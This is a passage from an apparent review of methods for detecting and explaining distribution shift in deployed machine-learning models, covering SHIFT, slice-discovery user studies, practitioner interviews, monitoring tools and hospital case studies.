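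Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on simulated data with ten variables, in which only a subgroup of about 8% of the records shifted. The table gives the power of the first-stage tests and, in the other two columns, of two general tests for a difference between distributions. Each distribution had 2,000 records according to the paper's appendix, but 8,000 according to the main text.

| Shift in the subgroup | SHIFT | Kernel conditional independence test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
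|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Covariate shift | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

SHIFT was the most powerful method, but it still missed 44% of the outcome shifts. Detecting a shift was again easier than finding the affected subgroup. SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with only 42% accuracy in the covariate experiment, compared with 74% for the outcome shift.

Two further simulations tested the second stage. In the first, the relation between the outcome and two of four variables changed, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%. One of these changes was too small to matter at the chosen tolerance, and SHIFT flagged only the other variable. In the second, two inputs shifted, but one had almost no effect on the outcome. SHIFT flagged only the other input, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and the score method of Kulinski and colleagues flagged both. The score method correctly detected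 that both inputs had changed, but it was not designed to test whether the change harmed the model.

### Two corrections on real data

Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict hospital readmission at an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall, but by 15.4 points in the subgroup that SHIFT found in the covariate test, which made up 41.8% of the target patients.

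The second stage ranked the number of emergency department visits highest for both the covariate and the outcome shift. The researchers suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals. They checked the data extraction software and found that it did count visits differently. After they corrected this, which retraining the model would not have done, the covariate test was no longer significant. They don't report how much accuracy the correction restored, but the finding is convincing because they confirmed the cause outside the statistical analysis.

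Their other study used a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The researchers trained it on people in Nebraska. When they applied it to people in Louisiana, accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup with about half of the Louisiana records. SHIFT flagged demographic variables as an explanation. The researchers therefore updated the model only for this subgroup, using the demographic variables and the old model's predictions, and compared the result with two broader updates. The table gives the ROC-AUC, in percent.

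| Model | Everybody | Subgroup where the old model got worse | Subgroup where full retraining did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 69.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Retrained on all variables, for everybody | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Updated on employment variables, for everybody | 73.0 | 64.9 | – |
| Updated on demographic variables, for the subgroup only | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update scores best, but its lead over full retraining is small in the first two columns, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The lead is much larger in the last column, but the estimates there are very uncertain, with intervals of 24.6 to 59.2 for full retraining and 46.8 to 83.6 for the targeted update. The researchers also chose the subgroup in that column because full retraining had done badly on it.

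The comparison doesn't show that SHIFT chose the right variables, either. Part of the gain may come from keeping the old model outside the subgroup and reusing its predictions inside it, which would help because only 2,000 Louisiana records were available for the update. A better test would apply the same kind of update to the same subgroup with other sets of variables.

The first stage also works on embeddings. In the CivilComments data, a toxicity classifier was only 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest, but SHIFT found evidence of a subgroup in which a covariate shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Its second stage needs variables people can understand, so the researchers instead compared the comments by reading them and by using a language model. Comments about politics, society, race and identity were more common in the affected subgroup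 in the target data.

### Why small samples flag too many variables

SHIFT's second stage flags an explanation when the test fails to reject it, which can happen because the explanation is good or because there are too few records to show that it is bad. Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, SHIFT will flag the true explanation at least 95% of the time if it is among the candidates. Nothing limits how many wrong explanations SHIFT also flags, and they acknowledge that their tests are likely to flag more than necessary.

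SHIFT is most likely to wrongly flag variables that explain only part of a fall. Suppose a variable accounts for 3 points of group B's 10-point fall. The remaining 7 points exceed the tolerance by 2, so SHIFT should reject the variable. But with 1,000 test patients from each period, a simple comparison of error rates would reject it only about 13% of the time, and otherwise it would stay on the list. Raising that rate to 80% would take about 24 times as many patients. SHIFT is less likely to wrongly flag a variable that explains nothing, because the whole fall is left unexplained, and the first stage has already found that fall to be too large.

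At this stage, a stricter significance threshold makes the list of findings longer, not shorter as it normally would, because fewer explanations are rejected. SHIFT's charts also use the p-value as the "strength" of a flag, which can mislead an operator because a high p-value may only reflect a small sample. Singh and colleagues recommend a minimum subgroup size of at least 100 records for reasonable power, but the example shows that even several hundred can be too few.

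Even with more data, SHIFT would still flag some irrelevant variables. In the hospital, the source risk is 10% for every A patient and 30% for every B patient, so the risk identifies the group. Because SHIFT lets every candidate explanation use the source risk, an explanation based on the weekday of admission would reproduce the target readmission rates perfectly, and SHIFT would flag the weekday however many patients the hospital had. An operator can check for this by testing an explanation that uses only the source risk. If that is enough to explain the fall, a flag on the weekday, or even on the patient's group, adds no evidence that the variable was involved.

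## What user studies show

Singh and colleagues found the miscounted emergency visits partly because they knew how to read their own method's output and what to check next. Someone else might have drawn a different or false conclusion from the same output.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this for slice discovery in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a neural network to recognize objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and planted no errors, so the network's weaknesses were natural. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), ran Domino and PlaneSpot on the photographs of each one, and kept each algorithm's top four slices. As a baseline, they drew four random slices per object from the photographs in which the network had missed that object. This gave 60 slices, 20 from each algorithm and 20 random.

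The participants were 15 computer-science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four of each kind, and didn't know which algorithm had produced them. For each slice, the student saw the 20 top-ranked photographs, with red borders around the network's failures. The student described one group on which the network seemed to do badly, marked the photographs that fitted this hypothesis, and rated how hard it was to write. Three students saw each slice, and the 15 students wrote 180 hypotheses in total.

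To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for photographs that fitted its wording, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 photographs that CLIP rated closest to the object's name. They excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs, which left 136 to score.

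The first column of results comes from this procedure. The other two come from alternatives that the researchers also tried.

| Slices | Correct, main method | Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | Correct, with a stricter search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Under all three methods, only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on the comparison. For example, the network found broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photographs but in 88% of those that CLIP rated closest to "broccoli". A group with an accuracy of 60% would count as a weakness under the main method, even though the network does slightly better on it than on broccoli photographs overall.

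Domino's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The significance tests treat the hypotheses as independent, but each student wrote several and three students described each slice. Domino groups photographs by their CLIP embeddings, and the researchers also used CLIP to search for matching photographs among the same test images, which could favour Domino's slices. Even with this possible advantage, more than a quarter of the Domino hypotheses that the researchers checked were wrong. An operator who acted on one of these might pay for new photographs of a group that the model already handles well.

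### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Developers often judge a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit one description. With either algorithm, students matched about 13 of the 20 photographs to their description, compared with 9 for random errors. They also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe.

But coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. The number of matching photographs had a rank correlation of 0.06 with correctness and a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the algorithms' slices. With only about 85 hypotheses, a weak correlation of perhaps 0.25 is still possible, but it would be a poor reason to skip the check.

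A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm selects images that the model gets wrong. Suppose 400 of 2,000 photographs of stop signs show snow, and the detector finds the sign in 90% of the snowy photographs and 80% of all the photographs. It still misses 40 snowy signs, and an algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors could return 20 of them as a slice. Everybody would describe this slice as "stop signs in snow", and the description would fit all 20 photographs. But it would be wrong to conclude that the detector has trouble with snow, because it does better in snow than elsewhere.

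Johnson and colleagues think slice discovery algorithms tend to produce such slices because they are designed to return groups with many errors. With tabular data, a rule such as "patients over 70" avoids this problem because it covers every such patient, whether the model was right or wrong. With images, a person writes the description after seeing a selection of mostly failures. Several students asked to see more than the top 20 photographs, and one wanted to retrieve others to check the description.

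Later tools make that easier. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) builds on the finding with SemSlicer, which tries to collect every example that fits a description so that the user can measure the error on the whole group. *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to summarize the errors in a slice and lets people search for images in plain language. The summary alone would not help with the stop signs, because it too would mention snow. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) still aims for slices that are as coherent as possible, to make them easier to interpret. This is reasonable, because people can only check a hypothesis they can put into words, but they still need to check it.

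### Three readers, three hypotheses

The students often disagreed about the same slice. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

Two annotators compared the descriptions in pairs. The count was generous because a pair counted as equivalent if either annotator thought so. Under this rule, 48 of the 120 pairs were equivalent, but both annotators considered only 26 equivalent.

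Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. In a pilot study, people could write whatever they liked, and they often joined two groups with "or", as in "giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal". The main study allowed only one group per slice, so two students who saw the same mixture could each pick a different group. Disagreement can be useful to a team because it gives them several hypotheses to check. But if a single operator interprets the slice and acts on it alone, the response may depend on which operator it is.

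The study is also limited to one model and one kind of task, and its participants were students. The researchers point out that clinicians or content moderators know their own data better and might interpret slices differently. The study tested slices within a single dataset, not explanations of a shift between two datasets, and the students never had to decide what to do about a weakness they had found.

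### People looking for planted shifts

Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, studied a task closer to the operator's problem. They gave 60 people two sets of celebrity portraits, one "original" and one "new", and asked what had changed. Some of the new portraits had planted differences, which were glasses, smiles and neckties in one task and hats and facial hair in the other. Participants worked on each task for 10 to 20 minutes and could name up to five changes.

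The study compared four interfaces. In the *neighbour* version, participants picked a portrait that a shift detector had marked as suspicious and saw similar portraits from both sets side by side. In the *cluster* version, they picked one of ten groups of suspicious portraits. Each version measured similarity with either general-purpose image features or *shift features*, taken from a network trained to estimate how much more common a portrait was in one set than in the other. The table shows the average share of planted changes that participants found and the average number of false changes they named.

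| Interface | Glasses, smiles, neckties: found | False changes per person | Hats, facial hair: found | False changes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, general features | 29% | 1.40 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Clusters, general features | 27% | 1.80 | 50% | 1.40 |
| Neighbours, shift features | 53% | 0.53 | 70% | 0.93 |
| Clusters, shift features | 42% | 1.47 | 57% | 1.40 |

In the first task, people using the best interface found nearly twice the share of changes that people using the worst one did, so the way an explanation is presented matters. But even with the best interface, people missed almost half of those changes. The kind of change mattered more than the interface. Across all four versions, 58 of 60 people noticed the hats, but only nine noticed the neckties.

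The evidence for the individual differences is weaker. The researchers ran 30 significance tests, one for each planted change in six comparisons. Six tests gave p-values below 0.05, but none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The false changes are a bigger worry. People named at least one false change every two sessions with the best interface and nearly two per session with the worst. Olson and colleagues left testing a pair of datasets with no shift to future work, so the study does not show how many changes people would report when nothing had changed. They also had no group that received only an alarm, and they did not ask participants to choose a response to the shift.

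People can spot differences between datasets fairly well without any explanation if the datasets are small and the difference is clear. To check the labels in their benchmark, Dunlap and colleagues asked annotators to list up to five differences between pairs of image sets. In 76% of cases, the true difference matched one the annotator had listed. The annotators judged the matches themselves after seeing the answer, which probably raised the figure. Still, an explanation method has to be compared with showing people some old and new images.

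### Studies that measure preference

Other studies measure whether people like a tool or produce more with it. In *VLSlice* (2023), 22 participants looked for groups of images that CLIP associates with a word, such as the kinds of people it rates as resembling a "CEO". Half of them used an interactive tool that suggested clusters of similar images, and the others scrolled through a sorted list. Those with the tool collected about 85 more images per task, and their image groups were more coherent, but they did not find significantly more groups.

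Participants also rated the tool higher on ten of twelve questions, including whether their image sets captured systematic bias, where it averaged 6.3 out of 7 and the list averaged 5.0. The researchers did not test the participants' hypotheses on new images, so it's unclear whether this confidence was justified. Johnson and colleagues have since shown that such confidence can be misplaced even when the image sets are coherent.

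One feature of the tool does address the problem with the stop signs by displaying images that look like those in a slice but on which CLIP behaves in the opposite way. In the paper's example, a slice of men with glasses suggests that CLIP associates glasses with being a CEO, and the tool displays women with glasses, for whom the association is reversed. Johnson and colleagues recommend showing users this sort of counter-evidence.

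The studies with practitioners are small. In *HiBug2* (2025), four specialists in machine learning and computer vision said which of two slice discovery tools they preferred on four criteria, including coherence and insight. The session plan for *Divisi* (2025), a tool for exploring subgroups, included questions about why participants had focused on a particular subgroup and which of their past projects could have used such an analysis. These answers can help improve a tool, but they don't show whether the subgroup was a real problem.

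There is even less evidence for tools that explain shifts. One data scientist tried *Data+Shift*, a visual tool for investigating shifts in fraud data, while thinking aloud. *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020) drew on discussions with four experts, one of whom was a co-author.

Many methods have had no outside users. Kulinski and Inouye judged their transport maps by inspection and by PercentExplained, but Stein and colleagues showed that PercentExplained can be high even for a map of little use. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* applies its own method to human and synthetic speech. From the typical sound clips that the method selected, the researchers noticed that people pause before they start to speak, while the synthetic voices begin at once. They had not noticed this before, which is a point in the method's favour, but they were interpreting their own output.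 They write that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations of whole datasets, and they leave how practitioners would benefit to future work.

Studies with domain experts are also scarce. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) noted that researchers had not yet widely applied slice discovery in medical imaging, where doctors would be the natural testers.

None of these studies tested whether an explanation helps an operator choose the right response to a shift alarm, and we found no other study that did.

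### An experiment on decisions

Such a study would need shifts whose causes and best responses are known in advance, so the researchers would have to create most of them. The table lists five suggested cases, including two in which the operator should do nothing.

| What happens | Correct diagnosis | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Software starts to write "springfield" instead of "Springfield", and an unimportant feature shifts at the same time | Formatting error | Repair the software |
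| Most inputs shift, but the model's errors do not increase | Harmless covariate shift | Do nothing |
| The readmission rate in one group rises from 30% to 60% | Outcome shift in that group | Retrain the model |
| The target includes images from a scanner that the source lacks, and the model fails on them | New kind of record | Collect more data |
| Source and target are random halves of one dataset that happen to fail the shift test | False alarm | Do nothing |

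Published work offers material for several of these cases. The first comes from *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), where the feature importances of a tree-based domain classifier identified the unimportant feature instead of the misspelled place name. The fraud data in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* would suit the second, since between 54% and 70% of the 376 features shifted in each later window while the supervised classifier kept its performance. An operator who received a list of 200 changed features might retrain that classifier unnecessarily.

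The participants should be people who handle such alarms at work. Each would see some cases with the alarm alone and others with the alarm and an explanation. The researchers would rotate the cases so that each appeared equally often in both conditions. Everyone should be able to query the data, as operators normally can. A third condition, with the alarm and a random sample of old and new records, would show whether the explanation is better than looking at the data.

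A user study also needs to include wrong explanations, about as often as the method produces them in practice. Suppose operators choose the best action 50% of the time with the alarm alone, 80% of the time with a correct explanation and 20% of the time with a wrong one. If the method is right in 70% of cases, they will choose the best action 62% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, that falls to 44%, and they would be better off with the alarm alone. A study that showed only correct explanations would report 80% in both cases.

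User studies can use the errors that real methods make. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that labels the type of shift in a set of medical images. For shifts in how the images were acquired, it was right 89% of the time on average with 500 test images. Researchers could show radiologists these labels, including the wrong ones, and measure how often the radiologists notice a mistake.

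The study should score the diagnosis, the action and the time separately. An operator can choose the best action for the wrong reason, for example by retraining after every alarm, which would be right in one of the five cases. Time should be interpreted alongside accuracy, because an explanation that leads people quickly to a wrong answer doesn't help them. Results for the two "do nothing" cases should also be reported separately, because a ranking of features could make a false alarm more convincing.

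The main obstacle to a user study is the number of decisions it needs. Detecting a rise in correct actions from 50% to 65% with 80% power takes about 170 decisions per condition, if the decisions are independent. Thirty operators could provide that by handling six cases each per condition, but more would be needed because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. With three conditions, each operator would handle 18 cases, or three hours of skilled work at ten minutes per case. Johnson and colleagues collected 60 hypotheses per condition, enough to reliably detect a rise of about 25 percentage points.

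## How operators use explanations in deployed systems

Each kind of finding calls for a different response, and the kinds are easy to confuse. The table lists five common findings, each with a suitable response and a check to make before acting.

| Finding | Response | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Broken input, such as a column that goes empty on one date | Repair the pipeline and rerun the affected records | Compare some records with the system they came from, and look for a software change on that date |
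| Changed mix of patients or customers | Reweight the training data, or collect more data on groups the source lacks | Measure the model's error in each group that grew; if it is acceptable, leave the model alone |
| Changed P(Y\|X) | Label recent records and retrain | Confirm that staff still record the inputs and the outcome in the same way, and that the change is likely to last |
| One failing subgroup | Stop using the model for that subgroup, or fix it there | Measure the error on new records from the whole subgroup, including those the model gets right |
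| Harmless seasonal change | Do nothing | Compare with the same season in earlier years, and confirm from recent outcomes that the error has not risen |

The checks matter because the wrong response to a shift can do more harm than no response. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* warns about recalibration, which corrects a model's predicted risks after a label shift. Suppose a hospital estimates that the share of its X-ray patients with pneumonia has risen from 10% to 20%. The standard correction multiplies every patient's odds by 2.25, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes 49%. But if the real change is a new scanner whose images make the model overestimate the risk of pneumonia, the correction raises those estimates further.

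The paper's method tries to tell these cases apart without any new diagnoses. After detecting a shift, it estimates the new disease rate from the model's predictions and resamples the source images to match that rate. It then compares the embeddings of the resampled source with those of the target. If no significant difference remains, the method reports a label shift. If a difference remains, it reports a covariate shift and compares the model's predictions before and after the resampling to determine whether the disease rate changed as well.

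The researchers simulated shifts by resampling public collections of X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. The method identified 85% of label shifts with 500 target images and 95% with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it also identified 85% of the shifts that combined both types, though only about 75% in one collection of chest X-rays.

If there are too few images to detect a remaining covariate shift, the method wrongly reports a pure label shift, which would lead the hospital to recalibrate. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both are covariate shifts, so the hospital would still need its equipment records to choose between the first two rows of the table. Without outcomes, the method cannot detect a change in P(Y|X).

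### What practitioners do after an alarm

The October 2025 study *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* asked practitioners how they investigate such problems. The researchers held seven focus groups, each lasting 54 to 82 minutes, with 37 people from six organizations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described real incidents, including how each was discovered and how they found the cause.

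In four of the seven sessions, participants said they split their metrics by segment, such as country, device or type of customer. One team saw its model's predictions shift in every segment, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, because an outside event such as a national holiday usually affects only some customers. The cause turned out to be an outage in a system the model depended on. A shift in every segment is only a clue to an internal fault, since an outside event such as a pandemic can also affect every segment.

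In five sessions, participants found it hard to tell technical faults from harmless changes. They usually asked an analyst or another expert who knew about current sales campaigns or supply problems. Some teams also relied on colleagues, whom one participant called "our monitoring tool," to notice strange results.

Technical faults could take weeks or months to find. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that loaded the source data. Another discovered after several months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Only two teams had a graph of how data moved through their systems. One of them used it to find a faulty filter quickly, by looking for the step where the number of records dropped.

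No participant had put causal graphs into production to attribute shifts, although researchers have proposed this for years. The study covers only six organizations and relies on participants' accounts; the researchers did not examine dashboards or incident records. In these accounts, the useful explanations came mostly from simple counts, software records and conversations.

Other studies suggest that diagnosis is widely difficult. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, product websites and other sources. The most common complaint, found in 31 of them, was that faults are hard to locate among connected components. Thirty described gaps in skills or unclear responsibility. A better feature ranking would help little with this second problem if the team that receives the alarm cannot change the faulty software.

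### What monitoring products report

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* also compares the information that different products record:

| Products | Information recorded |
|---|---|
| Arize, Fiddler, WhyLabs | Feature statistics, prediction metrics and performance by slice |
| Monte Carlo, Datadog | Table metrics, details of data-processing jobs and graphs of their dependencies |
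| Vertex AI, SageMaker | Serving metrics and drift in inputs and predictions |
| Great Expectations, Deequ | Violations of rules that the user writes, such as a permitted range of ages |

For each feature, the teams in the study typically tracked the number of missing values, the minimum and maximum, the number of distinct values, and the distance between the old and new distributions. These figures are good for finding an empty column or a change of units, but each describes only one feature, so they would not reveal the replayed sensor in the earlier example.

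The division between products also slows diagnosis. A product in the first row may show that a feature has gone empty, while the record of the failed job that emptied it is in a product from the second row, so engineers have to connect the two themselves. The teams already stored the versions of their software and settings, but one participant said nobody automatically matched a new version with a sudden shift in the data.

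There is little public evidence about how well such products work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. Some vendors advertise how many teams or predictions they serve, which shows that people use a product but not that its alarms are correct or lead to better decisions.

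### Alarm fatigue

Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) silenced alarms after too many false ones, and could then miss a real drop in performance. Alarm fatigue also came up in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners. Respondents found alarm thresholds hard to set and wanted tools to recommend how to resolve a problem as well as report it.

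A hospital simulation shows how a standard threshold can produce constant alarms. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which emergency-department patients would be admitted, using visits from 2016 and 2017 at one hospital in Western Australia. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

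The population stability index for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25, the usual threshold for action, in 23 of the 24 quarters, but the model's performance declined mainly between 2020 and 2022. An operator who followed the threshold would have received alarms during long periods when the model was working well.

The choice of performance measure mattered too. The model's average ROC-AUC was 0.875 in the test years, slightly higher than 0.860 in training, so it still ranked patients well. But its forecast of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with almost zero in training. The department admitted about 62 patients a day, so a bed manager would have noticed this error.

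Williams and colleagues then retrained the model on a fixed schedule, without diagnosing any of the shifts. Retraining every three or six months reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, with no significant difference between the two schedules. Scheduled retraining is a useful baseline for explanation methods, because a diagnosis that always leads to retraining may add little to a fixed schedule. However, the retrained models' bed error also grew over the years, perhaps because each new model learned from all the earlier data, which gave recent changes little weight.

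Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals to change together. One team in the focus groups responds only when a feature has more missing values and the model's predictions have also shifted. If each signal gave a false alarm on 5% of days and the two were independent, both would give false alarms on the same day about once in 400 days. Real signals are rarely independent, so the improvement will usually be smaller. The rule would also miss a pure outcome shift, which changes neither signal.

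Another solution is to decide in advance how large a problem must be to trigger an alert. Singh and colleagues included a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance in SHIFT to avoid alarm fatigue.

### Cases from hospitals

Many hospitals may not regularly monitor their AI tools, and so may have no detected shifts to explain. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic. Most of the detailed cases therefore come from researchers working with past data or with models whose predictions doctors did not see.

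In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that predicts infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They ran it on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021 and compared the results with those for the previous year. The ROC-AUC fell from 0.778 to 0.767, which was well within the margin of error, but the Brier score worsened clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189.

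A difference in data sources, rather than the pandemic, may have been the cause. The previous year's data came from a research database that receives records between a day and a week late, after further processing, while the live model used data less than eight hours old. If a nurse measures a temperature at 8:00 but enters it at 14:00 with the earlier time, the research database will show a reading that the live model did not have at noon.

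To separate the two causes, Ötles and colleagues waited until the new patients' records had also reached the research database, then ran the model on both versions of the same patients' data. Any difference between these results had to come from the data systems, while a difference between the two years in the research database reflected changes in patients or care. Most of the performance gap came from the data systems. The researchers proposed ways to reduce the gap but did not complete a repair. Their evidence is strong because the comparison changed one cause at a time, whereas Shapley values only simulate such changes.

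*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) used feature importances to study data drift at Southampton General Hospital in England at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The model predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted. Its ROC-AUC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the pandemic to 0.826 on 4,726 visits during it. At the same sensitivity, it more often predicted admission for patients who went home.

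Each week, the researchers used Shapley values to calculate how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions. Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important, while the recorded complaint became less so. Judging from the patient records, these changes probably happened because fewer people walked in with minor injuries and because the hospital's software had no category for COVID-19, so staff often entered a vague complaint such as "unwell adult". The hospital later added the category, but a model trained before the pandemic would have treated it as missing information.

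In the first weeks of March 2020, the importances showed that patients were already behaving differently, although the model had not become significantly worse. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* likewise found that performance alone is a poor guide to whether the inputs have shifted.

However, the importance of breathing rate also peaked from December 2019, which the researchers suggest may reflect the flu season. An operator who saw only the graph could not have told an ordinary winter from a new disease. A fall in performance while the importances stay stable also does not prove that P(Y|X) changed, although Duckworth and colleagues argue that it must have. Average importances can stay the same while more patients come from a group for which the model predicts poorly. The study used past data and nobody changed the model, so there was no recovery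 to measure.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) updated a model that predicts death within two weeks. They simulated its deployment using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector compared the distributions of the model's predictions and did not need patient outcomes.

At one hospital, shifts coincided with changes in how often doctors ordered BNP, a blood test that helps to diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out blood clots. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model's ROC-AUC fell by 0.12. A plausible reason is that the model used test orders as a sign of what doctors suspected, so a missing result meant something different when doctors ordered fewer tests. At two other hospitals, an upgrade of a third test, for heart damage, caused no detectable shift.

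The researchers knew about the changes and chose the comparisons accordingly, so the detector did not identify the blood tests by itself. They report that updating the model when the detector raised an alarm significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. This supports retraining after an alarm, but it does not show that knowing the cause improved the retraining.

Singh and colleagues used SHIFT to find that emergency visits had been miscounted. This example comes closer to a complete case, but it lacks a figure for the accuracy regained.

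### When outcomes are missing

Three of the five checks in the opening table require outcomes, which are often unavailable when the alarm goes off. This may be why so few systems monitor P(Y|X) directly. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources that did, although many monitored inputs and predictions.

Waiting does not always help, because a model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the readmission model flags every patient in group B, and nurses phone flagged patients after discharge, which reduces group B's readmission rate from 40% to 25%. The new data will show an outcome shift in group B. If the hospital retrains the model on these data and calls only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it will stop calling group B, and the rate will return to 40%. The diagnosis "P(Y|X) changed" would be correct, but retraining, the usual response, would harm patients.

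Some teams in the focus groups avoid this problem by taking no action for a small random group, to see what happens without the model. Others cannot, because of regulations or the consequences of withholding help. In the hospital, withholding the call from 50 of 500 B patients would lead to seven or eight additional readmissions. Even then, a comparison with the other 450 would detect the effect of the calls only a little over half the time. A simpler first step is to record which patients received a call, so that an analyst at least knows the outcomes are not comparable with the old ones.

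### Causes outside the data

A feature ranking can include only the columns in its input data. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) lists causes of shifts in medical data that often have no column, including new clinical protocols, seasonal variation and changes in social behaviour. In Southampton, the ranking could highlight breathing rate and mode of arrival, but people had to identify the pandemic as the cause.

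Not knowing why a shift happened also makes it harder to decide how to respond. One focus-group participant described temporary events that entered the training data. The team's retrained model adapted to the new pattern, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared. Data collected during such an event may look the same whether the change will last a week or several years, but an analyst who knows that a sales campaign ends on Friday can advise the team to wait before retraining.

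Teams could keep a dated record of such events next to their software changes. A laboratory could notify the model's owners before it changes a test, which would give them time to prepare. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) argues for preventive and preemptive maintenance of clinical models, as well as responding to problems that have already appeared. If an alarm soon follows an event, the record can suggest a cause, but the two may be unrelated. The team would still have to test the suspected cause, for instance by rerunning the same data with the old software. Most of the focus-group teams had not reached this stage, and some had no way to record outside events at all.
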